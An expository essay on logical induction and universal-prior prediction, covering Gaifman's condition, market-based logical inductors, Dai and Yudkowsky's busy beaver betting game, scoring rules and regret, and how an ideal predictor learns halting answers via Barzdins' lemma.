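In 2013, Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther wanted a prior that also satisfies a condition of Gaifman's. Under this condition, the probability that every number has some property should equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. In other words, someone who has seen all the examples should believe the generalisation.

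Demski's prior doesn't meet this condition. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA can't prove it. PA can still prove each instance, such as "100 is the sum of two primes", so every instance has probability 1. The conjecture is independent of PA, so its probability stays below 1.

Suppose the only objects are whole numbers, each with its own name, and the prior gives probability 1 to the basic rules of addition and multiplication. Under the stronger condition, Goldbach's conjecture, if true, then gets probability 1 whether or not anyone can prove it. The same reasoning applies step by step to sentences with more layers of "for every" and "there is", so every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. This includes independent sentences, whose answers are therefore built into the prior.

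Such a prior can't even be limit-computable, because its values would determine whether a given program prints digits forever, which no guessing program can do. More generally, Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no limit-computable set of beliefs can satisfy Gaifman's further condition, avoid certainty about sentences that nobody could prove or refute, and be coherent even in a weak sense. Limit-computable beliefs must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, and Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman's.

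### Prices, traders and exploitation

Even a limit-computable prior may give very poor probabilities until proofs are found. For example, a program could give every sentence probability 0 and change this to 1 when it finds a proof. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but it would be useless for judging conjectures. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues propose, is meant to give sensible probabilities earlier.

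"Logical Induction" describes a stock market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that PA can prove in at most n characters.

A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares each day based on the prices so far. The trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². We value the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that elementary logic can't yet rule out from the published theorems. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of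 prices that no efficient trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as ruling out unbounded profits for efficient traders with a finite tolerance for risk.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. From that day on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, which means the market is not a logical inductor.

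Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove either φ or ψ alone. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one of the sentences must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader who could repeat this purchase indefinitely would exploit the market, so the prices of φ and ψ must eventually add up to at least $1.

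Logical induction uses a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. The original requires prices that no bookmaker can exploit, even one who knows every theorem, whereas logical induction requires only prices that traders with limited computing time cannot exploit.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm works as follows:

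1. It takes the first n traders from a list that contains every efficient trader.
2. It gives each trader several copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any trade that could make a copy lose more than its budget.
3. It combines all the copies into a single trader, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's trades, whichever sentences are true.

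An example with one sentence and two traders shows how the algorithm sets prices. At a price of p dollars, the first trader buys 0.9 − p shares and the second buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.4, and each trade comes to 0.05 shares after weighting. The trades cancel, so the algorithm sets the price at 70 cents. The weighted traders resemble the panel of forecasters in the universal prior.

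The combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so its total gain never exceeds $1. The budgets limit the weighted losses of all the copies to $2 in total. If one copy's profits grew without limit, its share of the combined trader's profits would eventually outweigh those losses and push the total gain above $1. That is impossible, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

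The search in step 4 always succeeds because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Without this rule, some sentences would have no workable price. One example is a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 80 cents". If its price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy, but at 80 cents or more it is false and everyone should sell. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a new sentence of this kind is priced each day, the prices approach 80 cents. Chalmers's paradox about a reasoner who considers "I do not believe this sentence" therefore doesn't force a logical inductor into contradiction, since its prices can stay close to the threshold.

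### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the known properties of logical inductors are proved by showing that some efficient trader could exploit prices that lacked the property. For example, the price of each sentence must approach a limit. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying a share at 40 and selling it at 60 forever.

Prices can also become accurate long before a proof appears. Suppose a program takes a number n and always prints 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. PA can prove it for each particular n by running the program, which might take 10ⁿ days. On day 10, the proof for n = 10 is still almost ten billion days away. But a trader could buy a share in one of these statements whenever its price on day n is below 90 cents, wait for the proof, then repeat this with another statement. Each purchase eventually earns at least 10 cents.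 If there were infinitely many such opportunities, the trader would exploit the market, so the price of the nth statement on day n must approach $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without proofs. After checking enough of the claims, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before verifying it.

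If no efficient method predicts a family of answers, a logical inductor's probabilities settle on the right frequency. For example, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, assuming there is no shortcut for predicting such digits. It also learns connections between statements. If exactly one of three statements must be true, their probabilities end up summing to about 1, even while nobody can tell which one is true.

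Logical induction answers Shalizi's objection by allowing uncertainty about theorems, but only while the reasoner is still thinking. On any given day, a theorem can have a price well below $1, and a new proof can change the price of a conjecture that seems related to it. In the limit, however, the prices are coherent, so they give every theorem probability 1 and learning a theorem would not change them.

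An independent sentence keeps a probability strictly between 0 and 1 even in the limit. To see why, suppose its price fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share at each of the following prices:

| Price of the share | Total spent | Value of all shares if the sentence is true |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50 cents | $1 |
| 25 cents | 75 cents | $2 |
| 12.5 cents | 87.5 cents | $3 |
| 6.25 cents | 93.75 cents | $4 |

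The trader never spends more than $1, but the possible value of the shares grows without limit. No theorem will ever refute the sentence, so the shares could always still pay out, and the trader exploits the market. Selling shares in the same way prevents the price from rising to $1. If the shortest program that prints an independent sentence has k bits, the sentence's limiting price is at least a constant times 2^(−k) and at most 1 minus the same amount, so the bounds keep simpler sentences further from 0 and 1.

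The limiting prices can also predict ordinary data. We add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that the axioms don't constrain, and treat the price of a sentence about them as the probability of a string of bits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution dominates the universal prior, so it has the same kind of guarantee against any computable human.

The reverse is false, since on some strings M's log loss is greater by as many bits as one likes. This is because the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of complete consistent extensions of PA, and M gives it none. Dai and Demski had already pointed out that M is not the best prior one can define, and logical induction provides a natural example of a better one. But the limiting prices, like M, are not computable, so this is a comparison between two ideals. The prices on any given day are computable but have no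 such guarantee.

### Halting and consistency

A logical inductor's probability that a program halts approaches 1 if the program does halt, because Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove this by describing the run. The probability approaches 0 if PA can prove that the program never halts. The inductor doesn't need to be told whether the program halts. For any family of halting programs that an efficient method can list, it also learns to predict that they will halt, however long they run.

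The remaining programs never halt, but PA can't prove it. For these, the price of "this program halts" settles somewhere above 0. However, if an efficient method lists programs that all run forever, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. The market eventually assigns almost no probability to these programs halting within any time that we can specify in this way, but it never rules out that they halt. The same is true of some programs that do halt, but only after an enormous time.

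The consistency of PA gives a similar result. A logical inductor becomes confident that no proof of f(n) characters or fewer derives a contradiction from PA's axioms. But the sentence "PA is consistent" is independent of PA, so the probability the inductor assigns to it converges to a limit below 1. If Lucas's mathematician were certain of the sentence, she would give it a higher probability. Conditioning the inductor on the sentence produces a logical inductor for PA plus that sentence, but the same difference then arises over the consistency of the larger theory.

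### Why the guarantees say little about a real contest

If the market's prices form a logical inductor, a mathematician whose method is no slower than an efficient trader's cannot keep finding mispriced sentences with a limited risk of loss, because she would then be exploiting the market. This result is similar to the dominance bound, but it applies to a computable agent that assigns probabilities directly to sentences.

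The guarantee is weak because it sets no date by which her profits must end. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so its prices could all be 0 for the first billion days. The dominance bound at least gives a specific number of bits once someone has chosen a machine and a human.

The algorithm does imply a limit, but an enormous one. Because the combined trader gains at most $1 and the weighted losses total at most $2, trader number k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 100 with a budget of $1, this is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If that trader earns 10 cents each time the market underprices a certain kind of theorem, the proof allows the market to make that mistake more than 10³¹ times. The limit applies only to the number of profitable trades, and each one may take a very long time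 to pay out.

No improvement could provide a general deadline. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines for smaller and smaller margins. If the price was outside a margin after its deadline, no proof would exist. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of every non-theorem has a limit below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can compute the deadlines.

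The algorithm is also extremely slow, since it finds its prices by trying one possibility after another, and it has no way to focus its computation on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They list 17 properties that earlier authors had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics. They designed logical inductors to have two of these, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and ten more follow from those two. Efficiency is not among the twelve, so the theory supports the claim that uncertainty about mathematics can be rational more strongly than the claim that a machine using it would outperform a mathematician.

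### What a correct probability would be

A theorem has a clear correct answer, and the only issue is how soon a reasoner approaches it. Whether an independent sentence has a correct answer depends on whether it has a truth value. Poonen's equation, for example, has no integer solution, although ZFC can't prove this. If a person assigns 95% to "no solution" and a logical inductor settles on 60%, the person is closer to the truth, with a log loss of 0.07 bits against 0.74. But the inductor's market never pays out on the sentence, so no trader can profit from the difference.

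As with that equation, anyone who knows that a sentence of this type is independent also knows the answer. The hard part is telling equations with no solution from those whose smallest solution is enormous, or programs that run forever from those that halt after a very long time. If PA proves nothing false about halting, a logical inductor's limiting price for "this program halts" is exactly 1 when the program halts and below 1 when it doesn't, so anyone who could read the exact limits would know every answer. But the limiting price could be 0.9 for a program that runs forever, which is a poor forecast when used as a probability.

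Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, give a different account of what the correct probability might be. They model the community of mathematicians as a machine that adds questions to a list and answers them by a partly random process. The probability of an answer is the chance that the community would eventually settle on it. They also ask whether mathematics itself might be random in this way, apart from anyone's uncertainty. For an independent sentence, however, a community that made no mistakes would always answer "undecidable", which doesn't help someone who wants to know how likely the sentence is to be true. If the community does make mistakes, the probabilities include them, just as an agent that learns from a panel of mathematicians learns the panel's errors.

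Some independent sentences have testable consequences. Suppose a mathematician gives a proposed axiom for set theory a probability of 90%. She must then give at least 90% to the claim that it doesn't contradict the other axioms. If a contradiction turns up, she loses at least 3.3 bits. If none turns up, her confidence may still be misplaced, because a consistent axiom can be false.

The continuum hypothesis can't be tested even in this way. Gödel's and Cohen's methods show that adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC proves no new sentences of arithmetic, so no computation could count for or against it. One judge could give it 10% and another 90%, and both could be coherent and agree about every halting question. The logical induction criterion requires the probability assigned to the hypothesis to converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, but doesn't determine that value.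 If the hypothesis has a definite truth value, one of the two judges is closer to it, but the answers to halting questions wouldn't show which. If it has none, neither judge is more accurate about it, and we could only compare how well they predict something else, such as whether set theorists will adopt an axiom that settles it.

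## Whether the result depends on how predictions are scored

The dominance bound limits the agent's log loss, but people also use forecasts to make decisions, and a decision can change when a probability moves slightly past a threshold. In a June 2009 discussion with Yudkowsky, Dai described two games scored by correct guesses or winnings instead of log loss. He argued that in both games the exact agent loses to a rule anyone could follow.

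### An adversary that knows the agent's forecasts

In the first game, each player names the next bit in every round. The agent names the bit it thinks more likely. An adversary with uncomputable powers works out which bit that is and writes the other one, so the agent is wrong every time.

Dai compares the agent with the rule "always say 0", which is right whenever the agent names 1. The agent must name 1 infinitely often. If it named only 0 from some round on, the adversary would write only 1s from then on. A program can print such a sequence, so the agent would learn to expect 1s and start naming 1, which is a contradiction. The rule's lead over the agent therefore grows without limit.

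The rule is right about half the time. The agent gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least a million bits in a million rounds. Suppose 60% of those bits were 0s. A short program that estimates the chance of a 0 from the results so far would lose only about 971,000 bits. By the dominance bound, the agent could then lose only slightly more than that, but it has lost at least a million. The share of 0s must therefore approach one half.

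By the same reasoning, no computable predictor can do better than coin-tossing by more than a constant number of bits, so a computable human would find the sequence as unpredictable as the agent does. The agent also fails to predict the digits of Chaitin's Ω, though a predictor with a suitable oracle could predict them all, as Aaronson's essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out.

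The adversary could do the same to anyone whose guesses it can work out in advance. If it targeted a computable human who doesn't guess at random, she would be wrong in every round. A program could then print the sequence by simulating her, so the agent would make only finitely many mistakes.

### Why the agent's probabilities approach one half

Yudkowsky replied that the relevant proofs concern probabilities, not guesses. He expected the agent's probabilities to approach 50%, so that it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the sequence as a fair coin.

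The dominance bound proves him right. The rule "always say 50%" loses exactly n bits in n rounds. If its description has K bits, the agent loses at most n + K. Suppose that in some round the agent gives the bit that occurs a probability of 1/2 − ε. Its loss in that round is

−log₂(1/2 − ε) = 1 − log₂(1 − 2ε) ≥ 1 + 2.88ε.

Over all rounds, 2.88 times the sum of the ε's is at most K, so the sum is at most about 0.35K however long the game lasts. Because the ε's are positive, their sum can stay finite over infinitely many rounds only if they approach 0, so the agent's probabilities approach 1/2.

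If K is 10, for example, the agent can lose only 10 bits more than coin-tossing in the entire game. This limits how often it can be badly wrong:

| Probability given to the bit that occurs | Loss beyond 1 bit | Most rounds in which this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | at least 1 bit | 10 |
| 40% or less | at least 0.32 bits | 31 |
| 49% or less | at least 0.029 bits | 343 |
| 49.9% or less | at least 0.0029 bits | 3,462 |

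The agent is wrong in every round, but its forecasts are always close to 50%. Counting correct guesses treats 49.9% and 50.1% as opposite answers.

The agent could also guess at random, choosing 0 with the probability it assigns to 0. If the adversary knows the probabilities but can't predict the guess, the agent's expected number of mistakes is n/2 plus the sum of the ε's. If K is 10, that is at most 3.5 more mistakes than expected from tossing a coin.

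### Which scores allow a constant bound

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score from stating the probability she believes. Log loss and squared error are both proper. Squared error penalizes a 70% forecast by 0.09 if the event happens and by 0.49 if it doesn't. Regret is the amount by which a forecaster's total penalty exceeds a rival's.

Squared error also allows a constant limit on regret for every sequence, if we change how the agent updates its panel of forecasters. After each answer, we multiply a forecaster's weight by e^(−s/2), where s is its squared error, and we use the weighted average of the forecasts as the agent's own. If the average has squared error S, the total weight falls at least as far as if every forecaster had error S, because the function e^(−s/2) is concave in the forecast. After any number of rounds, the total weight is therefore at most e^(−A/2),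 where A is the agent's total squared error. It is also at least 2^(−K) × e^(−B/2), the weight of a forecaster that started at 2^(−K) and has total error B. Comparing the two gives

A ≤ B + 2K ln 2,

or about B + 1.39K. This modified agent isn't quite the same as M, whose weights follow log loss.

No such limit exists when predictions are scored by counting correct guesses. The adversary can make every guess wrong for a player who doesn't randomise, while either "always say 0" or "always say 1" is right at least half the time. Randomising reduces the player's shortfall against the better of these two rules but doesn't remove it. Over a million tosses of a fair coin, any player averages 500,000 correct guesses, but the better rule, chosen after the tosses, averages about 500,400. This gap grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

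The result also depends on how the agent turns its probabilities into guesses. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a game in which a player pays $3 a round and receives $5 for naming the colour a die will show. A dealer uses a fixed rule to choose between two dice, one that shows black two-thirds of the time and one that shows white two-thirds of the time. A player who knows the rule and always names the likelier colour makes about 33 cents a round on average. If she instead guesses at random, naming each colour with the probability that it will come up, she is right only five times in nine and loses about 22 cents a round.

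*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses less randomness. Its basic method forecasts the past frequency of 1s plus random noise, which shrinks to about one percentage point after 10,000 rounds. The noise makes guesses unpredictable when the frequency is near one half, but rarely changes them when it is near two-thirds. The expected regret relative to the best fixed forecast grows at most like √n when forecasts are scored by correct guesses, and at most like log n when they are scored by squared error.

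| What counts | Limit on regret after n rounds | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | K bits | any computable forecaster |
| Squared error, with adjusted weights | about 1.39K | any computable forecaster |
| Wrong guesses, without randomising | can reach n/2 or more | the better of two fixed guesses |
| Wrong guesses, with suitable randomising | grows like √n | the better of two fixed guesses |

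A good score under one proper rule also doesn't ensure good decisions. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimising forecasts for a single rule, such as squared error, can't guarantee low regret for everyone who acts on them. Suppose it rains on 600 of 1,000 days. A forecaster predicts 100 days perfectly, 60 of them rainy, and says 49% on the other 900. Her total squared error is about 227, which is better than the 240 of someone who says 60% every day. But a person who bets on rain when the forecast is above 50%, and against it otherwise, wins 460 of 1,000 bets with her forecasts and 600 with the constant one.

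### Betting on busy beaver numbers

Yudkowsky asked whether the agent would make an endless series of bad bets only against a superior adversary, or also in some more natural case. Dai answered with a game based on busy beaver numbers. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, with the number of states doubling each time. The first three runs of ones have lengths 1, 6 and 107.

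In every round, each player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 1 scores 2^(−100) points whatever the bit is. A bet on 0 scores 1 point if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. The expected score of a bet on 0 is the probability that the bit is 0, so a player should bet on 0 only if she thinks that probability is above 2^(−100).

A person who knows how the sequence works can bet on 0 in rounds 2, 9 and 117, then bet on 1 forever. If she bet on 0 throughout the next run instead, she would win 1 point at the end of it but give up BB(8) × 2^(−100) points along the way. BB(8) is so much larger than 2^100 that she would give up far more than she won, and her net loss would be even larger in later runs. She would give up little by betting on 0 in a few well-chosen rounds, but no program can keep choosing the right rounds.

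Hutter shows that after n 1s in a row, the universal prior M gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits needed to describe n. This probability is higher when n has a short description, so the agent considers a 0 more likely when n is 2^20 than when n is a typical number of similar size.

In Dai's game, these descriptions can refer to the runs the agent has already seen. If the last run had L 1s, the agent gives a relatively high probability to a 0 after 2L or 3L² + 4 more 1s. Whenever this probability is above 2^(−100), it bets on 0 and loses. When the 0 does arrive, the agent has usually bet on 1, because describing the new busy beaver number takes more than 100 bits even given all the earlier busy beaver numbers. Doubling the number of states ensures this for all sufficiently late runs.

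### What the losing bets cost

The agent loses 2^(−100) points on each losing bet. Suppose a program needs 20 bits to copy the earlier runs and encode that something different comes next, plus the bits that describe where the next 0 goes. If 2^70 rounds in a run then have short enough descriptions, the agent loses 2^70 × 2^(−100) points, or about a billionth of a point, between one busy beaver number and the next.

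The agent also loses at most about 14 points over the whole run of 1s. It bets on 0 only if its probability of a 0 is above 2^(−100), so it loses fewer points on each bet than that probability. Over the run, these probabilities add up to at most 0.69 times the agent's log loss on the 1s. The program that copies the earlier runs and then prints 1s forever keeps that log loss to about 20 bits, and 0.69 times 20 is about 14.

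Dai concludes that the agent does infinitely worse than the person, since it makes losing bets after every busy beaver number. But his argument has a gap, because the agent learns from its failures. If none of the first billion runs ended in a round with a short description, programs that predict such an ending have lost weight. A program that predicts it only in run n must also identify that run, which takes roughly log₂ n more bits. The loss the argument guarantees in run n is therefore closer to a billionth of a point divided by n, and it disappears once n is so large that the extra bits push every probability below 2^(−100). The guaranteed losses total less than a millionth of a point, so they don't show that the person's lead grows without limit.

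A small change to the scoring lets the person's lead over the agent grow without limit, even without an adversary. Suppose that after n 0s, a correct bet on the next 0 earns n² points instead of 1. The agent then bets on 0 whenever its probability is above 2^(−100)/n². This threshold falls by 2 log₂ n bits, more than the roughly log₂ n bits needed to identify the run. The agent therefore keeps making losing bets, and the number per run grows. The person still does best to bet on 1, because busy beaver numbers grow far faster than n².

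Even so, the agent's average loss per round shrinks towards zero, because the runs grow so quickly. Dai anticipated this objection and proposed a slower sequence, in which each run length is the smallest number that needs more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier run lengths. This version doesn't work as stated, because the runs are too short. Every number smaller than the run length has a description of at most 100 bits, and there are fewer than 2^100 such descriptions if each marks its own end, so a run is shorter than 2^100 rounds. "Always bet on 1" therefore earns less than 1 point per run, while "always bet on 0" earns exactly 1. Requiring more than 200 bits would make the runs long enough for "always bet on 1" to be the better rule again.

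### Why the dominance bound still holds

The bound limits how much better the person's probabilities can be, but "always bet on 1" is a rule for action, without probabilities. We have to supply some to compare log losses.

Suppose she gives a 0 a probability of 2^(−101) in every round after the first few. This leads her to the right bets but adds a tiny loss for every 1. After 2^200 rounds, far fewer than BB(8), these losses total more than 2^99 bits. She could reduce them by lowering the probability as the run continues, for example to about 1/j² in round j. But her loss on the 0 would then be twice the base-2 logarithm of the run length, which is over 400 bits for any run longer than 2^200.

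The agent does much better. The rule table of an 8-state Turing machine takes at most about 83 bits to write down, so a program of 83 bits plus a constant can print the run of BB(8) 1s and the 0 after it. The agent's log loss on that sequence is therefore at most about 83 bits plus a constant. To lose so little on the rare 0s, it has to give a noticeable probability to a 0 in many other rounds with short descriptions, and it makes its bad bets in those rounds.

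Dai instead has the person assign probability 1 to the bit in round i being 1 if the definition of the sequence puts a 1 there, and probability 0 otherwise. These probabilities are always right and have no log loss, but no program can calculate them all. The person can still prove that "always bet on 1" earns more in the long run than "always bet on 0". The dominance bound doesn't apply to the probabilities that justify this rule, because they are uncomputable even though the rule is computable.

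### The objection that the person was told

Yudkowsky had doubted that an earlier version of the game was fair, because the person knows what the sequence is, while the agent has to work it out. His post *Complexity and Intelligence*, where Dai first raised the example, suggests why this matters. In it, Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that, like the aliens' box, answers halting questions, and he argues that an observer would have to trust it from the start.

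A person who saw only the bits of Dai's sequence would face the same difficulty. She would see runs of 1, 6 and 107 1s, then a run too long for her to watch to the end. Many other sequences begin this way, and "always bet on 1" does badly on some of them. If each later run were twice as long as the one before, the agent would soon learn the pattern and win a point at every 0, while the person would keep collecting 2^(−100) points a round. Her success therefore depends on reliable information about the sequence.

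However, giving the agent the same information doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we write the definition of the sequence on an extra tape that all its programs can read. Programs that don't use the definition and print the next 0 after 2L 1s would still have weight, and no program could use the definition to print all the correct run lengths. The argument for the version with growing prizes still applies, so the agent would keep making losing bets. The person can trust what she was told and rule out a 0 after 2L 1s, but the agent can never give that possibility zero probability.

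### Reasoning with numbers nobody can compute

Dai's earlier example, the belief that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), shows how a person can act on such probabilities. If she earns BB(101) points for correctly guessing 0, her expected score from that guess is BB(101)/BB(100). She can prove that BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the guess is worth more than a guaranteed 1 point.

Demski found it hard to see how such beliefs would lead to action in general, because the person has no specific number for the value of each choice. Dai admitted that for some pairs of choices the person could not prove that either was better, and that he had no theory of how to decide between them. He later noted that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement, used a similar idea. Dai wanted a machine that could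 also make changes that were only likely to be improvements, which would require a way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

The example of 1/BB(100) doesn't by itself give the person an unlimited advantage. BB(100) is a single whole number, so some program prints it, such as one that runs the 100-state machine that takes longest to halt and counts its steps. That machine's rule table takes at most about 1,730 bits, so the mixture includes a forecaster that outputs exactly 1/BB(100), with a penalty of roughly that many bits. For BB(2^100), the same method needs about 10^32 bits, although a person can write the number in a few symbols. The dominance bound holds in both cases, but its constant is too large to be useful in the second. The person's lead is unlimited only if she reasons about an endless series of such numbers, as she does in the busy beaver game.

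## Where the agent's knowledge of halting comes from

The agent loses points on Dai's busy beaver sequence, which is uncomputable. The list of all halting answers is also uncomputable, but the exact agent would predict it very well. Suppose we list every program, shortest first, and write 1 if it halts and 0 if it doesn't. The agent forecasts these answers one at a time, and a halting oracle reveals each answer after the forecast. If the agent's programming language is reasonably compact, it loses only a few hundred bits over the first million answers, because they depend on one another so heavily that a single number determines them all.

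### One number settles the whole list

If we know that exactly m of the first n programs halt, we can find out which ones by running all n in parallel until m have stopped. The others will never stop. The number m takes only about log₂ n bits to write down.

Janis Barzdins published this observation in 1968, in a result known as Barzdins' lemma. It holds for any set whose members a program can list. According to *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, a program given n needs at most log₂ n more bits, plus a constant, to print the first n answers. For some sets, it needs at least log₂ n more bits.

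To get a bound on the agent's loss, let n be 2^k. A program that prints the first 2^k answers must contain k, m and some fixed instructions. At least one program on the list runs forever, so m is less than 2^k and fits into k bits. It takes about 2 log₂ k bits to write k in a form that marks its own end. The agent's total log loss on these answers is therefore at most about

k + 2 log₂ k + c,

where c is the length of the instructions plus a constant. For a list whose length isn't a power of 2, we can use the next power up, which adds at most about one bit. The total loss on n answers is thus at most log₂ n plus much smaller terms.

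If n is 2^20, or 1,048,576, the main term is 20 bits and k takes another 9. If c is 300, the agent loses at most 329 bits, while someone who always says 50% loses more than a million. To beat this limit, a mathematician would have to lose less than one bit per 3,000 questions on average. The agent loses more than one bit each time it gives the right answer a probability below 1/2, so it can do this at most 328 times in the whole list.

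The short description takes an extremely long time to unpack, because we have to wait for the slowest halting program to finish. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) combines Barzdins' results to show that, for some sets of this kind, the first n answers have a description of about log₂ n bits, but under any computable time limit, the shortest description that can be unpacked in time grows in proportion to n.

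### The agent never becomes perfect

No program can answer every halting question correctly, but the exact agent isn't a program, so this doesn't settle whether the agent can. A result in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) shows that it can't for lists written in an optimal programming language. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language.

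In such a language, the number of halting programs of up to n bits has no description much shorter than n bits. If we had this number, we could find every halting program of up to n bits, collect their outputs and print a string that is not among them. A much shorter description of the number would therefore give us a program of fewer than n bits that prints this string, which is impossible because no program of up to n bits prints it.

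We can compute the number from the full list of answers, so the list has no description much shorter than n bits either. If M gives a string a high probability, that string has a short description once we know its length. The agent therefore can't give the correct list a probability much above 2^(−n), and its total loss is at least n bits minus a constant.

Together, the two bounds show that the agent loses about one more bit, on average, each time the programs get one bit longer and the list doubles. On a decidable family, its total loss would stop growing.

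### How the agent narrows down the number

A toy list of eight programs, A to H, shows where the losses occur. Five halt, in the order A, C, F, B, G, and the other three run forever. Suppose the mixture contains only nine predictors with equal weights, one for each value of m from 0 to 8. The predictor for m waits until m programs have halted, then predicts that those programs halt and the rest never do.

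The predictors for 6, 7 and 8 wait forever and print nothing. The exact agent has the true probability of every output, so these three have no effect on its forecasts after rescaling. The six predictors for 0 to 5 remain, and feedback eliminates those whose number is too low.

| Program | What happens | Agent's probability for the right answer | Predictors left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | halts first | 5/6 | 1 to 5 |
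| B | halts fourth | 2/5 | 4 and 5 |
| C | halts second | 1 | 4 and 5 |
| D | never halts | 1 | 4 and 5 |
| E | never halts | 1 | 4 and 5 |
| F | halts third | 1 | 4 and 5 |
| G | halts fifth | 1/2 | 5 |
| H | never halts | 1 | 5 |

The probabilities in the third column multiply to 1/6, so the agent loses log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, on the whole list. All of this loss comes from A, B and G, each of which runs for longer than any halting program before it. The agent loses no bits on the programs that never halt, so it learns nothing from being told that they never halt.

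Without feedback, the agent would have kept all six predictors throughout. It would have given the right answer a probability of 5/6 for A, 4/6 for C, 3/6 for F, 2/6 for B and 1/6 for G, and lost about 6 bits in total. The real mixture contains many other programs, so its forecasts would differ, but the bound on its loss comes from the same kinds of predictor.

### Why Ω is harder to predict

The first n bits of Chaitin's Ω also settle the halting questions for all programs of up to n bits, but the agent predicts them no better than a coin. The definition of randomness in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) makes this exact. A sequence is random relative to fair coin-tossing if there is a constant c such that, for every n, M gives its first n bits a probability of at most c · 2^(−n). Ω is random in this sense, so the agent's loss on the first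 n bits is at least n bits minus a constant, and the dominance bound limits it to n bits plus another constant.

This is compatible with the agent's good record on halting questions, because the halting list contains the same information as the bits of Ω but is much longer. There are about 2^n programs of up to n bits, and the first n bits of Ω are enough to determine which of them halt. For n = 20, the agent loses about 20 bits on either sequence, but that loss is spread over 20 questions on Ω and about a million on the halting list.

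We can also compare the first n bits of Ω with the first n halting answers. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a lower bound of n − log₂ n − 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, minus a constant, on the length of a program that computes the first n bits of Ω when given n. For a million bits, the bound is about 999,971 minus the constant. By Barzdins' lemma, the first million halting answers need only about 20 bits plus a constant.

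"No better than a coin" refers to the total loss, but individual forecasts can still stray from 1/2. Hutter and Muchnik construct a random sequence that, like Ω, a program can approach from below, and a universal prior that gives the correct next bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed share of the sequence's positions. They put 8/9 of the prior's weight on one carefully chosen hypothesis. Because the sequence is random, the agent must lose all but a constant amount of these gains at other positions. It isn't known whether every universal prior has this defect.

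### A simple rule that also learns from feedback

The toy list suggests a rule that doesn't need the universal prior. We run each program for as long as the longest-running halting program revealed so far, and answer "never" if it is still going. On the toy list, this rule gets A, B and G wrong and everything else right. The rule is computable because, once we are told that a program halts, we can run it to the end and count the steps.

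A theorem by Bienvenu and colleagues implies that the rule rarely errs on the full list if the programming language is optimal and the questions come in order of program length. Let T(n) be the longest running time of any halting program of up to n bits. The rule runs each n-bit program for at least T(n − 1) steps, so it errs only on those that halt after more than T(n − 1) steps.

There can't be many such programs, for the following reason:

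1. Write the number of halting programs of up to n bits in binary, and replace its last j digits with zeros.
2. Run all these programs until that many have stopped. Fewer than 2^j of the halting programs are now still running.
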